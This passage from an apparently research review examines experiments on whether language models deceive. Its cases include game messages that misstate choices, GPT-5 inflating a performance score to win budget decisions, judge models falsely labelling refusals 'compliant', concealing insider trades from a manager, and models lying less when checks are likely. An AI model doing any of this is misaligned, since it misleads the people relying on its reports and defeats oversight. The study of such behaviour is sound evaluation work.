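With positively worded questions, the instruction increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 percentage points under the first rule and 3 points under the second. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. By the arithmetic above, 7.5 points of Gemma's effect were fixed and 4.5 followed the payoff. Most of the effect apparently came from something other than Alpha's stated aim, perhaps an association between profit-driven traders and secrecy. But the models did poorly on questions about the payoff rules, and a model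 that did not process the reversal would produce the same pattern. Shkolnikov therefore treats the comparison as exploratory.

*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes a smaller reversal, in which GPT-OSS-20B answered the same math questions under prompts that praised either caution or confidence. It hedged in three or four of 24 runs under the caution prompt and in one of 24 under the confidence prompt. The change in prompt reverses the reward for a style of answer rather than for a particular falsehood, and the difference in hedging is only two or three runs.

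### Experiments that change how much a falsehood helps

Most experiments on incentives and deception vary how useful lying is, but not which lie is useful. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had eight models play short games against another player. The model chose option A or B and sent a message before the other player chose. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it named the option the model had not chosen. In the main game, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a false message could benefit the model.

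They compared this with two variants. In the first, the other player chose before the message arrived, so the message could not affect the outcome. In the second, every reward was zero. The table gives the number of deceptive messages in 144 games.

| Model | Competitive game | Message arrives too late | All rewards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku | 2 | 0 | 1 |
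| Mixtral 8x7b | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 13 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70b | 71 | 25 | 32 |

Five of the models deceived significantly more often in the competitive game than in either variant. The comparison with late messages is especially useful because the rewards were identical and only the timing changed. Misreading is also an unlikely explanation, since the model had made its choice one turn earlier. But both variants only removed the incentive to lie, without reversing the goal.

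Taylor and Bergen also found a strong imbalance in a cooperative game called Stag Hunt, where both players do best if both choose A, and B is the safe option. Models said A and chose B in 164 games, but said B and chose A in only 8. Taylor and Bergen regard this as consistent with self-serving deception. But the counts aren't adjusted for how often the models chose each option, which matters because a model can falsely say A only after choosing B. In the usual form of the game, a player who chooses B also gets the same payoff whatever the other player does, so a model gains nothing by falsely promising A. A habit of sending cooperative messages would explain the imbalance about as well.

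An informal experiment with GPT-5 varied the size of the stakes. GPT-5 played an analyst whose team would get a favorable budget decision only if it reported a performance score of at least 90 percent. The true score in its data was 71.3 percent. In some conditions a high score would prevent a budget cut, and in others it would win an increase. The experimenter called deception defensive in the first case and acquisitive in the second.

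GPT-5 inflated the score in about 28 percent of attempts when a $1 million budget cut was at stake, and in 2 percent when a $1 million increase was. With $3 million at stake, the rates were about 64 percent for a cut and 20 percent for an increase. It never inflated the score when the budget would stay the same, or when nothing suggested that the report would influence the decision. Each condition had only 50 attempts, but the lack of inflation in the last two conditions is evidence against a general habit of exaggerating.

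An overstated score was the useful falsehood in every condition, so this did not reverse the goal either. The experimenter could reverse it by having the company give more money to the weaker team, so that an understated score would help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not repeat GPT-5's pattern. Sonnet 4.6 often wrote that the scenario looked like a test, so its answers are a poor guide to what it would do outside one.

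In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that agents who shared a goal deceived more often than agents with opposed goals. They ran a simulation in which GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources and talked freely, with prompts that did not mention deception or strategy. Agents with aligned goals deceived in 28.65 percent of their messages, compared with 21.65 percent for competitors and 19.31 percent for groups with mixed goals. If deception simply followed the benefit of misleading others, the competitors should have deceived more than the agents with aligned goals.

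This is partly because competitors talked less and hoarded resources instead. When they planned to mislead, they mostly withheld information, which a count of false messages misses. Planned rounds outnumbered impulsive ones by about four to one among competitors, and the ratio was roughly reversed among aligned agents. Fabrication also became two to seven times as common in later rounds, as the shared settlement's supplies ran down. The aligned agents' false messages may therefore include many careless reports made under pressure. Switching between aligned and competing goals doesn't reverse which falsehood helps the agents, so the comparison can't show whether their errors followed their goals.

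### What a reversal leaves undecided

Even if the errors clearly reverse when the goal changes, two explanations remain. The agent valuing machines for the seller might read unclear records generously, or it might read them correctly and report a higher value. In either case, its errors would change from too high to too low when it worked for the buyer.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much each result should change someone's mind. Suppose that before seeing any errors, the auditor assigns a probability of 40 percent to random error, 30 percent to fixed bias, 20 percent to goal-following bias and 10 percent to deceptive intent. She then estimates how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. One-sided errors would be very unlikely if errors were random, and likely under the other three explanations. Errors that follow the reversed goal would be likely only under goal-following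 bias or deceptive intent.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of one-sided errors | Probability afterward | Chance errors follow reversed goal | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 40% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Fixed bias | 30% | 0.7 | 48% | 0.05 | 6% |
| Goal-following bias | 20% | 0.7 | 32% | 0.8 | 60% |
| Deceptive intent | 10% | 0.8 | 18% | 0.8 | 34% |

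She updates the probability of each explanation by multiplying it by the chance of the evidence under that explanation, then dividing by the total of these products. For intent, this gives 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is 18 percent of the 0.434 total. The one-sided errors nearly rule out random error and make fixed bias the leading explanation.

The reversal then raises the probability of intent to 34 percent by nearly eliminating fixed bias. It doesn't help separate intent from goal-following bias, because she judged the new evidence equally likely under both. The odds stay at 1.75 to 1 in favor of goal-following bias, so repeating the test on thousands more machines could never raise the probability of intent above about 36 percent.

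Evidence that distinguishes between the two would have a much larger effect. Suppose the agent's private notes give a machine's correct value just before it reports a false one. If she expects such notes half the time when the agent means to deceive and one time in twenty otherwise, finding them would raise her probability of intent from 34 to 84 percent.

### Signs that the model knew the truth

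Some of Lynch and colleagues' judges left notes of this kind. In one case, Mythos Preview reasoned that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT", added that this label would teach future models not to behave that way, and answered "compliant". The published reasoning is only a summary, and even the full reasoning may not reflect why the model answered as it did. Still, this note is much stronger evidence of a knowing falsehood than a count of errors could be.

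Other judges seem to have convinced themselves that the false label was correct. One argued that a model that refused its operator had complied, because it had followed its developer's guidelines. To rule out this argument, Lynch and colleagues added a stricter definition that counted any refusal or delay as non-compliant, whatever the reason. Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, and the other Claude judges' rates fell to between 6.7 and 23.3 percent.

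If the judges had been willing to write any label that protected refusals, a clearer definition should have made little difference. The drop in false labels suggests that many of them depended on an interpretation under which they could pass as true, as in motivated reasoning. But a deceiver may also want an excuse, so the drop doesn't rule out deception. Under the stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave no valid label in 75.6 percent of cases, mostly because it refused to choose, while Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2 percent.

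Lynch and colleagues also tried the original definition with an explicit option to decline. Claude judges usually declined, but several still gave false labels, at rates from 4.4 percent for Mythos Preview to 26.7 percent for Sonnet 4.6. When the consequence was reversed, the rate was at most 3.3 percent. These false labels are harder to excuse because the judge could have avoided the unwelcome consequence by declining.

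One auditing agent accurately described a refusal and then labeled it "compliant". An automated system that read only the label would have used the transcript wrongly, but anyone who read the description would have learned the truth. The agent had the facts, but it probably wasn't trying to mislead a human reader, because it described the refusal openly.

A private plan can also be a sign of knowledge. In *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of several games. In each round, an agent privately planned an action and an announcement, made the announcement, and then acted. In a game about ordering cheap or expensive meals, GPT-5.2 acted against its announcement 96.7 percent of the time. In almost all of those cases, the announcement had already differed from the private plan.

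In a game where someone had to volunteer, GPT-5.2 acted against its announcement 29.2 percent of the time, but only 4.5 percent of those cases were planned. Typically it announced that it would volunteer, then changed course after seeing that others had offered. Simply comparing its words with its actions would count both planned and unplanned cases as deception. Taylor and Bergen avoided this problem by having the model act before it sent its message, so a false message misdescribed a choice it had already made.

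Shi's design may also encourage the planning it measures, because Shi asks each agent for a plan. In earlier one-round games, where the experimenter assigned the promises, nine models broke them in more than half of the scenarios, mostly without mentioning this in their reasoning. That omission doesn't prove the models were unaware of breaking the promises, since a model may represent a fact without writing it down.

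Researchers can also check what a model knows without reading its reasoning. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and answers the same question correctly without that instruction. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) detected deception by measuring how strongly a model says it believes its own statement. Low reported belief identified deception with scores of up to 0.99 when the researchers had induced it and 0.89 when they had not.

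In the valuation case, the auditor could ask the agent what each machine was worth in a new session with no client, though Shkolnikov's objection to later questioning would apply to the answers.

### Whether errors shrink when checking is likely

Testing whether the errors become less frequent when they will probably be caught could help to separate intent from goal-following bias. Someone who knowingly writes a false report has a reason to stop then, but someone who sincerely misreads the evidence doesn't know there is anything to catch.

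Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tried an early version of this test in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023). GPT-4 played an investment manager that received an insider tip, and it traded on the tip less often when told that discovery was likely. The comparison measured how often GPT-4 made a forbidden trade, not how often it lied about one, and the model is now several generations old.

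The newer *DecepEval* compares deception across fields. When researchers added incentives or pressure to deceive, models deceived in 37.2 percent of software engineering scenarios, compared with more than 70 percent in medicine, law and finance. The paper suggests that software tests may make false claims easier to expose. But the fields differ in many other ways, including what developers train models to do, and nobody varied the chance that a claim would be checked while keeping the task the same.

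In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models which parts of an input had influenced their answers, and varied the rule for checking those claims. A verifier could test a claim by changing one part of the input several times and seeing how often the answer changed, but it could test only some of the parts.

Suppose changing one fact would alter the answer half the time, so the truthful importance score is 0.5. The penalty is the squared difference between the reported score and the verifier's measurement. With only three trials, the measurement is noisy, so a truthful report loses about 0.08 points on average when the verifier checks it. If the verifier mostly checks facts that the model calls important, the model can avoid the penalty by reporting that no fact mattered. If the verifier picks facts at random, a report of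 zero loses about 0.33 points per check, four times as much as a truthful report.

When Zhang and colleagues spelled out the payoffs, five commercial models switched almost completely between suppressing and reporting the truth as the rule changed. These models can evidently take checking into account when someone describes the incentives, but this result doesn't show whether they do so unprompted in an ordinary work report.

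A warning about checks could also reduce errors by making an agent more careful. In the seller's run, the agent made 30 high errors and 10 low ones. If a warning that the appraiser would check every estimate made it more careful in general, the counts might fall to 15 and 5, which is still three to one. If the warning only deterred it from exaggerating, the high errors might fall to 12 while the low ones stayed at 10. An auditor who recorded only the high errors would find similar drops in both cases.

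The second pattern still doesn't prove that the agent lied, because an agent that expects to defend its estimates may weigh the evidence more evenly. A better test would have the agent record its reading of each machine before anyone mentions a check. If those readings were accurate and only the final estimates depended on the chance of being caught, misreading could not explain the difference.

Shkolnikov's trading experiment comes close to this design, because the insider tip was in the model's context throughout. He varied whether Alpha's manager, Amy, already knew about the tip. The models preferred concealment more strongly when she didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, although concealment earned Alpha nothing in this comparison. Misreading the tip would not explain why the models' preference depended on what Amy knew.

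The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when he worded the question positively, but only 8 and 1 when he worded it negatively. The comparison also changes two things at once, because if Amy knows about the tip, a denial can't mislead her and she would recognize it as false. A follow-up experiment did not establish that the effect depended on the chance of changing Amy's beliefs.

### Deceptive-looking answers with other causes

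Shkolnikov considers the result about Amy's knowledge real evidence that misleading someone can influence a model's preference. His broader argument is that most deceptive-looking answers don't come with such evidence. He describes four mistakes that researchers make when they move from an answer to its cause:

- In *deferred commitment*, they take a later answer about a choice as proof that the model had made the choice earlier.
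- In *selection misattribution*, they assume that the model preferred the answer it gave, although random sampling may have picked a less preferred one.
- In *utility misattribution*, they take a preference for a false answer as a preference for misleading someone.
- In *emergence misattribution*, they credit the model with inventing a strategy that came from its prompt or training.

To demonstrate the second mistake, he gave models a log of twenty equipment events and asked yes-or-no questions about it. Before a model answered, he measured which answer it favored. Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so an unlikely answer can still appear. In most cases the sampling settings ruled out the false answer. In the remaining cases, about one response in five was false, even though the model favored the true answer.

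He then had a random selector, instead of the model, choose "yes" or "no". Its choice did not depend on the log or the reader, and it gave the false answer about 53 percent of the time. A reader who saw only the transcript would have found false reports about a log that the model could read, with no sign that they had been chosen at random.

The reversal test protects well against this mistake. A random selector doesn't respond to the current goal, so over many trials its errors won't switch sides when the goal does. The test also protects against some cases of the third mistake, because a standing preference for one false answer would stay the same when the goal changed. The test can't rule out a bias that follows the goal.

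Shkolnikov tested the fourth mistake by adding to Alpha's instructions in steps. Some versions gave Alpha the goal of keeping its gains and said it would lose them if it named a private source. Others also told Alpha to describe the trade as the product of public analysis. That instruction increased the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Giving Alpha a motive to conceal therefore had much less effect than giving it both a motive and a tactic. Shkolnikov did not preregister this experiment, and it doesn't show that models can't devise such a tactic themselves.

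Where the strategy came from matters for Shkolnikov's question of whether a model has objectives of its own but, as with habits learned in training, it doesn't settle whether a particular report was a lie. His definition of deceit allows someone else to supply the objective, so a valuing agent that knowingly misled the buyer on the seller's instructions would still count as deceitful.
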